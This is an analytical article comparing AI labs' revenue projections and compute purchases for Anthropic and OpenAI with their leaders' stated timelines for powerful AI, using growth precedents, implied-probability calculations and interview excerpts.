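| Anthropic, Nov 2025 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs on Anthropic, Nov 2026 | 11.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 (average) | 1.8 (average) | 1.4 to 1.55 |
| OpenAI, Dec 2026 | 2.7 | 3.0 | – | – | – |

Goldman's multiple of 11.3 for 2026 mostly reflects revenue that Anthropic had already earned when the bank presented its model. Goldman's multiples for later years, 2.6 for 2027 and then about 1.8, are almost the same as those in Anthropic's own plan from a year earlier. Anthropic had outperformed that plan since then, and its expected revenue for 2026 was now 3.4 times as high. Goldman started from this higher revenue and assumed that growth would slow on the same schedule.

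In all three longer forecasts, revenue grows roughly tenfold from 2026 to 2030. New Street's figures for Anthropic and OpenAI's September figures for itself both imply that revenue will multiply by an average of about 1.8 each year. Goldman's imply 1.8 or 1.9, depending on which 2030 figure is right.

These averages are far below recent growth. Epoch AI fitted trends to each lab's revenue run rate from the time it passed $1 billion, and found that OpenAI's had grown by a factor of 3.4 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 10. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to a factor of about 7 a year after July 2025. Both firms budgeted for slower growth in 2026, by a factor of about 2.2 for OpenAI and at most 4 for Anthropic. Anthropic then grew much faster than it had budgeted for, though that doesn't settle whether labs keep such forecasts low on purpose.

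OpenAI's December projection is an exception, because it has revenue growing slightly faster in 2027 than in 2026. A lab might project such an acceleration if it believed it was about to sell something much more capable, but this one is small, and rounding could account for some of it. Growth would also have to slow to about 1.5 times a year after 2027 if OpenAI still expects $350 billion in 2030.

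Apart from that one year, the projections contain no obvious point at which AGI arrives and customers rush to buy it. The forecasters could still have assumed that AGI will arrive. On Goldman's figures, Anthropic would add more than $150 billion in revenue a year, on average, in 2028 and 2029. Today's products might never sell that much, in which case a forecaster would have to assume far more capable AI just to keep growth from slowing faster. We therefore can't tell from the multiples alone whether a forecast includes AGI. We also need to estimate how much revenue AGI would bring.

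### Whether any company has grown this fast

These slowing multiples resemble those of a successful software firm, and Anthropic's bankers drew the same comparison. They valued the company at a multiple of its expected revenue, a common method for young software firms without steady profits, according to Wang. As reference points, they considered SpaceX and two companies that sell software: Palantir, which sells it to businesses, and Cloudflare, which also sells internet infrastructure. The bankers departed from the usual method mainly by using revenue expected two years ahead.

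You and Bye point out that it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to more than double it in a year. Goldman expects Anthropic to do so from $52 billion.

In 2025, OpenAI planned to increase its revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. Epoch AI searched the past fifty years of US business for companies that had grown that much, excluding growth that came mainly from mergers. It found seven that had done so in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Their median annual growth over those periods was about 30%. Epoch AI also found one faster company outside the United States. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five years after adjusting for inflation.

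The newest projections are even further from these precedents. OpenAI's revenue would grow from $13 billion to $105 billion in two years, according to its December figures. Anthropic's would grow from $4.6 billion to $136 billion in the same two years, according to Goldman's figures.

Measuring growth from $10 billion to $100 billion makes some companies look slower than they were at their fastest. Nvidia made almost all of that climb in two years near the end, slightly more than doubling its revenue each year from a base of about $28 billion. Its second doubling began at around $60 billion, somewhat above the $52 billion at which Goldman projects Anthropic will start 2027. Epoch AI found only two other companies that had more than doubled their revenue in a year from a base of over $10 billion. Gilead Sciences did it with a new hepatitis C drug and Cheniere Energy with a spike in gas prices,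 and both companies' revenue levelled off and declined over the next two years.

Nvidia has kept growing since Epoch AI made its comparison. Analysts expect it to take in $700 billion in 2027, according to estimates cited by Sada El-Balad. If they are right, Nvidia will reach the revenue that Goldman projects for Anthropic, and will do so three years earlier. This is only partly encouraging for the labs, because Nvidia sells the chips they use. Its growth depends on the same boom and would suffer if the labs' customers stopped spending.

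Epoch AI's search may have missed a company, because it had no complete database of company revenue and relied largely on AI models to suggest candidates, which it then spot-checked by hand. Still, a missed company would need to have grown more than twice as fast as Tesla or Meta to match OpenAI's 2025 plan.

The labs' projected growth slows much as a software firm's does, but their projected revenue is far larger. Goldman's $600 billion projection for 2030 is nearly three quarters of what analysts expect Amazon to sell in 2026. Anyone who cites the slowing growth as a sign that the labs privately expect an ordinary future has to explain why they also expect to be among the world's largest companies within four years.

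### Revenue so far

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard. Mint, citing the prospectus, reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. An amended prospectus quoted by Freedom Bunker put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion.

That was 47% more than in the second quarter, which had been 144% above the first. Some analysts doubted the valuations of AI companies because of the slowdown. Price cuts and contractual discounts accounted for about $600 million of the lost growth. But a company whose revenue grew 47% every quarter would still multiply it by about 4.7 in a year, much more than the factor of 2.6 that Goldman expects for 2027.

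Goldman's figure for 2026, $52 billion, already looks slightly low. Anthropic had booked about $33 billion by the end of September, so it needs about $19 billion in the last quarter to reach that figure. If sales held at the pace of late October, when the run rate was $81 billion, Anthropic would take in nearly $20 billion and finish the year at about $53 billion, which is New Street's figure.

OpenAI's revenue has grown less steadily this year. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that revenue rose by nearly 50% in that quarter, after a period of slower growth. In early October, the company tried to calm investors by giving them a target for its run rate (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*). According to EconoTimes, an earlier projection was for a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year,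 up from about $50 billion at the end of September. Two months later, the run rate was still about $50 billion, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

This makes the $105 billion projection for 2027 very hard to reach. If OpenAI starts the year at a run rate of $50 billion, it will have to finish at $160 billion to $190 billion, depending on whether the run rate rises steadily or faster later in the year. The run rate would have to more than triple within twelve months of a period without growth. By the same calculation, Anthropic would need to multiply its run rate by about two and a half to reach Goldman's figure for 2027, even if its sales stopped growing in November and December.

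You and Bye combined OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. They put the combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was $105 billion. It had roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grown 3.5 times in less than eight months of 2026. The labs count cloud sales differently, so the total mixes two accounting methods, but that matters little for changes this large.

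Growth may have been slowing even then. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and took around four months to double again. Adding Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October to OpenAI's $50 billion gives $131 billion, 25% more than in August. If that increase took about three months, the combined run rate was growing roughly 2.4 times a year, which is closer to the growth forecast for 2027 than to the growth in any of the previous three years. Three months of data is weak evidence of a slowdown, though.

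You and Bye give two possible explanations for the surge of 2026. It may have been a one-off, caused by firms quickly adopting AI coding tools once these became good enough for wide use in late 2025. Growth would then slow as it did after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI went from growing more than tenfold in a year to growing threefold. Or each new level of capability may start its own wave of adoption, in which case revenue will keep surging as long as AI keeps improving.

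The projections fit the first reading much better. They start from the higher level of sales and show growth slowing from there. Someone who expected AGI in 2027 or 2028 would have good reason to prefer the second reading, since AGI would be the largest new capability yet. A naive extrapolation by You and Bye shows how far the second reading could go. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but it means growth has to slow within that time unless AI transforms the whole economy.

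### The $40 trillion market

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale effectively suggested that the company could conceivably compete for about $40 trillion in revenue, Mint reported, a much larger figure than any of these. The prospectus did not use the usual term for this, "total addressable market". SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion in its own prospectus a few months earlier.

The sum is Anthropic's estimate of the economic value of the work that "knowledge workers" around the world did in 2025. It is more than a third of the world economy, which Epoch AI puts at roughly $110 trillion. Anthropic did not give a year by which it expects to sell any of this work, or estimate how much of it AI could do or what share of its value customers would pay. Goldman's $600 billion for 2030 would be 1.5% of the sum, and Anthropic's own projection for 2028 would be about 0.5%.

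The $40 trillion is nevertheless close to the size of the market AGI would enter, since AGI by most definitions could do nearly all knowledge work. Anthropic has therefore told investors how much that work is worth, and its 2028 forecast assumes that customers will pay it about 0.5% of that amount.

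## How much revenue AGI would have to bring for the two to agree

In 2028, revenue equal to half a percent of the value of the world's knowledge work could be either far too low or about right for a company that expects to have powerful AI by then. It depends on how likely the company thinks powerful AI is, how soon customers would pay for it, and how much of the money would go to Anthropic.

### The argument in five premises

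The argument that the forecasts contradict the timelines relies on five premises. Each of the four explanations of the gap implies that one of them is false.

| Premise | Explanation that denies it |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI will exist by a certain date | Leaders exaggerate how soon it will come |
| It will be able to do work of very great value | None of the four |
| Customers will put it to wide use soon afterwards | Deployment is slow |
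| The developer will receive a large share of the value | Value capture is low |
| The company's projection is the average of what it expects | Forecasts for investors are cautious |

If all five premises are true, revenue projections for the years just after that date should be enormous. If the projections are modest, at least one premise is false, but we can't tell which from the projections alone.

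Powerful AI could do very valuable work under any of these explanations, because Anthropic's definition more or less guarantees it. The company's prospectus gives a similar definition, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Such valuable work is less certain under other definitions, including Altman's, which depends on making discoveries.

Even so, a lab might receive only a small fraction of the $40 trillion that the world's knowledge work is worth. Suppose that two years after powerful AI arrives, customers use it for 10% of that work, pay 20% of what the work is worth, and divide their spending equally among three developers. (All three figures are invented.) The work would be worth $4 trillion, customers would pay $800 billion for it, and each developer would receive about $267 billion, which is roughly what Goldman's forecast implies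 for Anthropic in 2028. So a critic who points out that AGI would be worth trillions also has to say how much of the work AI would take over, what customers would pay for it, and how many developers would share the revenue.

### The probability a forecast implies

If a forecast is an average over two outcomes, one with powerful AI and one without, then:

forecast = p × (revenue with powerful AI) + (1 − p) × (revenue without it)

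Here p is the probability that powerful AI arrives early enough to affect that year's sales. Rearranging gives:

p = (forecast − revenue without) ÷ (revenue with − revenue without)

*Anthropic’s IPO valuation hinges on revenue forecasts two years ahead* (Wang, 2026) reported a range for 2028 with a midpoint of $195 billion. If Anthropic expected $100 billion that year without powerful AI and $500 billion with it (both figures are invented), the implied probability of powerful AI arriving in time to bring in that revenue would be (195 − 100) ÷ (500 − 100), or about 24%. If Anthropic instead expected $1,000 billion with powerful AI, the probability would fall to about 11%, so a lab with that expectation and a forecast of only $195 billion could not think powerful AI very likely to arrive in time.

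The result depends just as much on revenue without powerful AI, and $100 billion now looks low. Anthropic's run rate was already $81 billion in October 2026, so its sales would have to almost stop growing for that figure to be right. If Anthropic expects $150 billion without powerful AI, the two probabilities drop to 13% and 5%, and if it expects $195 billion, they drop to zero. Nobody outside the company knows which figure is closest to what it expects.

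The same equation can also show how much revenue powerful AI would have to bring for the forecast to agree with what Amodei says. In February 2026 he gave roughly even odds that it would arrive by early 2029. To earn money throughout 2028, it would have to arrive about a year sooner, and one in three is a reasonable guess at the odds he would have given for that. With $150 billion in ordinary revenue, the forecast matches those odds if powerful AI would bring Anthropic $285 billion in 2028. That is less than twice the ordinary figure, which seems small for AI that powerful, but perhaps not if customers have only just started to use it.

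### What a base case can leave out

These calculations don't work if the $195 billion is a base case, which can leave out even an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Here is an invented set of scenarios for 2028:

| Scenario | Probability | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No powerful AI in time | 50% | $150bn |
| Powerful AI arrives late in the year | 20% | $250bn |
| It arrives early, but customers are slow | 15% | $500bn |
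| It arrives early, and customers are quick | 15% | $1,500bn |

The base case is $150 billion because that row is the most likely. The average is $425 billion. If a forecaster raised the total chance of powerful AI to 60% and divided it equally among the last three rows, each would have a 20% chance, and the base case would still be the one without powerful AI. A chief executive could then truthfully say that powerful AI will probably arrive in time while showing investors a base case in which it doesn't. This works only if the revenue from powerful AI is very uncertain. If the company expected it to bring one particular sum, that outcome would be the most likely and would have to be the base case.

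Anthropic's $2 billion base case for 2025 was a poor guide even to ordinary sales. By mid-2025, Palazzolo and Efrati expected the company to beat it easily without anything like powerful AI (*It’s Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI’s Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*). That makes it harder to infer anything about AGI from a base case.

### Amodei's slow case

In the February interview, Amodei said he found it hard to see how AI would not generate trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. He was responding to Patel's suggestion that his views would suit someone who thought this was ten years away. In the slowest case Amodei thought plausible, powerful AI arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and takes two years to raise it to trillions. He suspected that it would happen sooner.

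He did not say whose revenue he meant, but it was probably the whole industry's. He had repeatedly declined to give figures for Anthropic and had discussed the industry instead, and his next answer was about how a small group of competing firms could make a profit. There is also some evidence that he meant Anthropic's revenue alone. When he first asked how long after powerful AI the trillions would start "rolling in", he was explaining why Anthropic had not bought more computing capacity, and he went on to imagine Anthropic with $1 trillion in revenue at the end of 2027. Both readings are therefore worth testing.

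This prediction is a stricter test of the projections than a date for AGI, because it already allows for slow deployment and it is about revenue, which is the part of the value that developers receive. If Anthropic's forecasts are far below Amodei's slow case, neither slow deployment nor developers receiving a small share of the value can explain the gap. Either the forecasts are cautious, Amodei was overconfident in the interview, or he has since changed his mind.

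The prediction is less useful for estimating when AGI will arrive, because Amodei does not think trillions in revenue require full AGI. He told Patel that existing methods were enough to produce trillions even if they fell somewhat short of a country of geniuses. Similarly, You and Bye expect that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion in annual revenue by August 2027 and AI then stops improving, it will still become a trillion-dollar industry as more customers adopt what already exists.

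### Level and shape

A projection can agree with the slow case in level (the revenue in a given year) and in shape (whether growth speeds up or slows down).

The latest projections for 2028 match the level on either reading. Anthropic's $190 billion to $200 billion alone is about "low hundreds of billions". Adding the roughly $146 billion that would fit OpenAI's September presentation gives about $340 billion for the two labs. The industry is already close to the slow case's 2028 level. Exponential View, a newsletter cited by You and Bye, estimated that generative AI as a whole had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026 and was approaching $200 billion by August.

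The size of the gap in 2030 depends on whether "trillions" refers to one company's revenue or the whole industry's. "Trillions" means at least $2 trillion, and Goldman's figure for Anthropic, $600 billion to $685 billion, is about a third of that. The gap is much smaller for the industry. Goldman's figure and OpenAI's $350 billion add up to about $1 trillion, and in mid-2026 the two labs earned between half and three fifths of generative AI revenue. If that share held, the industry would earn roughly $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion in 2030.

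Reaching $2 trillion in 2030 would require revenue growth to speed up, but Goldman and OpenAI both project that it will slow. OpenAI and Anthropic should book about $88 billion between them in 2026. If "low hundreds of billions" means $300 billion for the industry in 2028, revenue would grow about 1.8 times a year until then and about 2.6 times a year from 2028 to 2030. For Anthropic alone, growth would rise from 1.9 times a year to more than 3. Amodei told Patel that powerful AI might be compelling enough for revenue to grow three to five times a year, or even ten, when it was already in the hundreds of billions. In Goldman's and OpenAI's projections, growth falls to about 1.5 times a year by 2030.

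A revenue forecast in which growth slows may still include a chance of AGI, however. An average over many possible arrival dates has no sudden jump, even if revenue jumps in each possible future. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab expects revenue without powerful AI to be $100 billion in 2028, $140 billion in 2029 and $180 billion in 2030, and thinks powerful AI would multiply each figure by five. It puts the chance that powerful AI is already earning money at 10% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 30% in 2030. Its average forecast is then $140 billion, $252 billion and $396 billion. Growth slows from 80% to 57%, although revenue would rise sevenfold in 2029, from $100 billion to $700 billion, if powerful AI began to earn money that year.

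So the slowing growth rules out only a forecast based on a single scenario in which powerful AI reaches customers in a particular year and sales take off. The forecast could still be an average across scenarios that gives powerful AI a substantial chance. The level of projected revenue is more informative than its growth, because the average for 2030 is more than twice the ordinary revenue. But outsiders don't know how much ordinary revenue Anthropic expects.

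### From revenue to AGI

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has used revenue to estimate when AGI will arrive, rather than asking how much revenue AGI would bring.

In 2026 he observed that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and might keep growing at that rate. He thought the leading AI company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. By AGI he meant AI that contributes so much to AI research that removing it would slow the work more than removing the people would. Revenue below that range would mean AGI in 2026, which he thought unlikely. Revenue above it would mean that one company earned about a tenth of the world's income and the AI industry perhaps half or more, and by then AGI would probably exist. If Anthropic's revenue keeps growing tenfold a year, it passes $100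 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, which would put AGI between those dates.

Larsen himself expected the growth trend he assumed to slow at some point. Epoch AI estimated, with 90% confidence, that Anthropic's revenue was growing 8- to 12-fold a year, but that range accounts only for noise in past data, and Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows. Computing capacity could also limit growth. If Anthropic's capacity roughly triples each year, its revenue can grow tenfold a year only if each unit of capacity brings in more than three times as much as it did the year before.

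Larsen's dates depend heavily on the growth rate. Going from $100 billion to $10 trillion in revenue takes two years at tenfold annual growth, but more than four years if revenue triples annually and nearly seven if it doubles. Anthropic was ahead of the tenfold trend in October 2026, when its run rate was $81 billion, compared with about $61 billion if it had grown from $9 billion at the tenfold rate. But its run rate had grown by only a quarter in the previous three months, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. If Anthropic passes $100 billion early in 2027 and triples its revenue every year after that, it won't reach $10 trillion until 2031.

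Some critics call the argument circular because Anthropic could not earn $10 trillion a year without AGI, so anyone who predicts that much revenue has already assumed AGI. A sceptic who thinks AGI is twenty years away will also expect revenue to stop growing long before then, and extrapolating from past growth gives that sceptic no reason to think otherwise. One critic compared the argument to predicting that a puppy will grow into a giant because it doubled in size in a few weeks.

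Supporters had two answers. The first was that puppies have always stopped growing, but AI could in principle do everything people are paid to do, so there is no known size at which its revenue must stop growing. The second was that the argument is no longer circular if AGI is left out of it. At its current growth rate, AI would take over large parts of the economy within a few years, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

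The revenue growth that has already happened is evidence for AGI, though the critics are right that extrapolating it adds no separate evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance and thinks a year like 2026 is three times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. After seeing 2026, that person should raise the estimate to 43%. A sceptic can dispute the factor of three, perhaps because a useful coding tool that never led to AGI could have sold just as well. Revenue data can't settle that dispute, which is about what caused the growth.

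Other critics objected to the range. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year without having anything close to AGI, so $100 billion seems a low starting point. At the upper end, one defender of the argument conceded that AI not much better than today's might earn $10 trillion if it had another decade to spread through the economy. He therefore limited the argument to the next few years, because firms would not have time to rebuild every industry around slightly better models that soon.

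Anthropic's own forecast is inconsistent with Larsen's trend. Tenfold growth would give the company almost $4 trillion in recognised revenue in 2028, about twenty times what it projects.

### The AI Futures Project's method

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, based its simplest calculation on about $20 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies, growing by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave the result some weight but not much, because revenue trends change all the time and nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

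The group then looked for a nearer milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggested watching for when AI coding revenue is about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project built revenue into its main model as one of three ways to predict an "Automated Coder", a lower bar than AGI. An Automated Coder is AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

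The method links revenue to AI capability rather than to dates. The forecasters compared the leading AI company's revenue run rate with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guessed how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, then extended the trend to find the matching score. They used the rest of their model to estimate when AI would reach that score. This improves on Larsen's calculation because the estimated date changes if data centre construction slows or if AI speeds up its own development.

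The AI Futures Project says that a lab's revenue also depends on its profit margins and on how much of its computing capacity serves customers, and that the relationship might not continue. Its forecasters allowed for this by assuming that revenue is now growing fivefold to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. They gave the most weight to a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs to all three, and they admit that they may unconsciously have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

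Goldman forecasts that revenue will rise from $52 billion in 2026 to between $600 billion and $685 billion in 2030. Under the past relationship, that rise would correspond to a gain of about 16 or 17 points on the index. AI has been gaining about 15 points a year, so the revenue growth Goldman expects over four years would once have taken little more than one year of technical progress. Goldman must be assuming, explicitly or not, either that progress will slow sharply or that each improvement will bring in far less new revenue than before. The second seems much more likely, since an unusually large group of customers was ready to pay for the coding tools of 2026.

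### The 2025 projections and the latest ones

The table below shows how much revenue powerful AI would have to bring in for each projection to be an average consistent with the leaders' claims. The projections are real, but the ordinary revenue and the probabilities are guesses based loosely on what the leaders said and on sales at the time.

| Projection | Year | Projected revenue | Ordinary revenue (guess) | Chance of powerful AI in time (guess) | Revenue needed with powerful AI |
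|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025, base case | 2027 | $12bn | $10bn | 1 in 2 | $14bn |
| Anthropic, early 2025, best case | 2027 | $34.5bn | $10bn | 1 in 2 | $59bn |
| Anthropic, Nov 2025, best case | 2028 | $70bn | $50bn | 1 in 3 | $110bn |
| Anthropic, Aug 2026 | 2028 | $195bn | $150bn | 1 in 3 | $285bn |
| OpenAI, Dec 2026 | 2027 | $105bn | $60bn | 1 in 2 | $150bn |
| Goldman Sachs on Anthropic, Nov 2026 | 2030 | $600bn to $685bn | $400bn | 1 in 2 | $800bn to $970bn |

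The early projections fail the test badly. If Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, as it wrote on its website, $12 billion could be its average forecast for that year only if powerful AI added just $4 billion to its sales. No one at Anthropic can have believed that and also expected customers to start paying quickly. Even the best case would have needed only $59 billion, and Anthropic is on course to take in about $53 billion in 2026, although its prospectus still describes powerful AI as something to come. Anthropic's 2025 forecasts were so wrong about its ordinary sales that we can learn very little from them about its view of AGI.

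The latest projections are much easier to reconcile with the claims. Goldman's forecast is compatible with a 50% chance of powerful AI if Anthropic would earn $800 billion to $970 billion with it in 2030. Amodei told Patel that he expected three or perhaps four large AI developers, as in cloud computing. If they shared $2 trillion to $3 trillion equally, each would earn between $500 billion and $1 trillion, so Goldman's forecast is compatible with his slow case for the industry. It is still far too low if he meant trillions for Anthropic alone. OpenAI's figure for 2027 is also compatible with Altman's expectation of AGI by the end of 2026 if AGI would add no more than about $90 billion to OpenAI's sales in its first year.

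The two labs' combined revenue projections give a rough measure of how far the gap has closed. In late 2025, OpenAI expected its revenue to double between 2028 and 2030, to $200 billion. If Anthropic's best case of $70 billion had doubled too, the two would have earned $340 billion in 2030, about a sixth of $2 trillion. The latest figures put their combined revenue at about half of $2 trillion.

Most of that change probably reflects better sales of ordinary products. Anthropic's projection for 2028 rose by $125 billion between November 2025 and August 2026. If the guesses in the table are right, ordinary revenue accounts for $100 billion of the increase, and the extra revenue from a one-in-three chance of powerful AI accounts for the other $25 billion.

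## What spending on computing capacity reveals

A lab's orders for compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) are better evidence of what it believes than its revenue projections or its leaders' interviews. A lab that projects too much revenue may embarrass itself in front of investors, but it has to pay for the compute it orders even if it orders too much.

A lab also has to order computing capacity early. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). So the compute Anthropic uses in 2028 will mostly reflect what it believed in 2026 and early 2027, before it could know whether powerful AI would exist in time.

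### Why Anthropic did not order more

In the same interview, Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Two months earlier, Amodei had described the company's spending on it as more responsible than its competitors'. Patel thought this caution suited a company with more moderate timelines. He reasoned that AI that could do everything a Nobel Prize winner does would have a market worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected to have it within three years should want the biggest data centre it could get.

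Amodei replied that he was fairly sure of the technology but less sure how soon it would bring in money, and that a buyer of compute who misjudges the timing by a couple of years can be ruined. If Anthropic's run rate kept growing tenfold a year from about $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could order compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion in total. But if it did so and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, "no force on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy.

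| Revenue growth | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against $1 trillion a year of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000bn | None |
| Slightly slower | $800bn | $200bn |
| Fivefold a year | $250bn | $750bn |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100bn | $900bn |

Amodei's $800 billion example is the least convincing, because a company that had grown that fast could probably raise another $200 billion. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in November 2026, soon after its run rate reached $81 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

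A one-year delay would be much harder to survive. If the run rate climbed from $100 billion to $1 trillion during 2028 instead of 2027, sales for 2028 would be about $390 billion. Anthropic would fail even if it were right about everything else, because it would be more than $600 billion short in that year alone, over four times the $141.1 billion that thezvi reports it had raised by June 2026.

Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough compute for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for a tenfold increase every year. He accepted that Anthropic might have more demand than it could serve.

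Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a country of geniuses. He argued that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research for the lab. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was buying a trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

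Using the "country of geniuses" inside the lab would shorten the wait for customers, but the lab still wouldn't know when the geniuses will arrive. Anthropic would have to start paying for the compute on delivery, even if the geniuses hadn't arrived. Amodei asked what would happen if a lab had ordered compute for mid-2027 and the geniuses came in mid-2028.

### The industry's compute and Anthropic's

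Patel said that even on Amodei's longest timeline, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and it didn't seem to be building towards that. Amodei answered that the industry as a whole was building, at a guess, 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 (data centres are often measured by the electric power they use), and that this roughly tripled each year. That would give 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, about 100 in 2028 and about 300 in 2029.

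Each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the 2028 figure would cost $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year and the 2029 figure $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion. If Amodei meant the capacity added each year, the total in use would cost about 50% more. He concluded that the industry was on course for the multiple trillions of dollars that Patel thought a believer should want.

Amodei worked out these industry-wide figures in his head, and they assume that capacity will triple each year for three more years. They are also weak evidence about Anthropic, because the industry includes companies with other views and other sources of money. Patel supposed that Anthropic might have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. Amodei replied only that "these numbers are too small".

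Later in the interview, Patel said Amodei's caution made sense to him, but that it would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. Amodei said that was not his view and described his slow case, in which revenue reaches the trillions by 2030.

A compute order alone can't settle their disagreement. Suppose a lab thinks its revenue is equally likely to be $1 trillion or $250 billion, for an average of $625 billion. If it orders $625 billion of compute, there is a 50% chance that its revenue will fall $375 billion short of the bill. If it orders $250 billion, it survives either way but loses some sales in the better case. A prudent lab would order much closer to $250 billion, and an outsider who saw only the order might conclude that the lab didn't believe its revenue could reach $1 trillion.

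### Why a profit in 2028 looked odd

Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. Patel found this strange, because powerful AI might arrive that year, and a company that had just built it would surely want to spend everything on building more.

Amodei replied with a simplified model in which a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, so its profit is $50 billion. The lab has to decide in advance how much to spend on compute, but demand then determines how much of that compute serves customers and how much is left for research. The other rows below also assume $3 in revenue for each dollar spent on serving customers.

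| Revenue | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60bn | $20bn | $80bn | –$40bn |
| $100bn | $33bn | $67bn | $0 |
| $150bn (Amodei's example) | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| $240bn | $80bn | $20bn | $140bn |

The lab loses money but has plenty of compute for research if demand falls short, and makes a large profit at the expense of its research if demand exceeds expectations. Amodei told Patel that the lab becomes unprofitable once research takes more than half the compute, but by his own numbers it breaks even when research takes two thirds.

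Patel asked whether Anthropic was predicting a profit because it systematically bought too little compute. Amodei said no. He said demand was hard to predict and 2028 was the company's best attempt at a date. But Amodei's bankruptcy example suggests that Patel was at least partly right. A lab that orders too much compute can be destroyed, whereas one that orders too little only loses sales and research, so it makes sense to order less than the average demand forecast calls for and expect a profit. A company can therefore forecast a profit for 2028 and still think powerful AI may well arrive that year.

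Patel also questioned why research should get only half of the compute. Amodei answered that AI improves with the logarithm of training compute, so each further improvement of the same size requires several times as much. Raising research's share from 50% to 70% would cost another $20 billion and give the lab only 1.4 times as much compute for training. Patel thought even a small improvement to a genius-level AI could be worth a great deal.

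In practice, Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research than in the model. It spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. Serving customers took no more than 27%. This is closer to how Patel thought a believer in powerful AI should behave. But a lab that expected only ordinary progress would also have to keep training new models or lose its customers to labs with better ones.

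Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 fit the model's pattern for when demand falls short. Spending on compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue grew by 47%, but spending on compute grew by more than 75%.

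### How much Anthropic has agreed to buy

Press reports give very different totals for Anthropic's compute deals. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Reuters saw a confidential draft prospectus in September 2026 in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. After Anthropic published the prospectus in October, Kahawa Tungu (2026), a Kenyan news site, added up seven contracts and got roughly $637 billion. Tom's Hardware counted $782 billion to $807 billion. In November, Anthropic itself put the total at $900.9 billion.

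Most of the differences come from which deals each total includes and when Anthropic signed them.

| Supplier | September draft | October prospectus | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2bn | $161.2bn | Only on default |
| Google | $111.1bn | $114.5bn | Only for Google's breach |
| Amazon | $110bn | $110bn | Only for Amazon's breach |
| SpaceX's AI division | $84.5bn | $120.5bn | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
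| Microsoft | $31.4bn | $44.9bn | Only for breach or late delivery |
| Nscale | – | $44.6bn | In limited cases |
| Lambda | – | $41.3bn | Partly |
| AMD | $20bn | $20bn | Only for AMD's breach |
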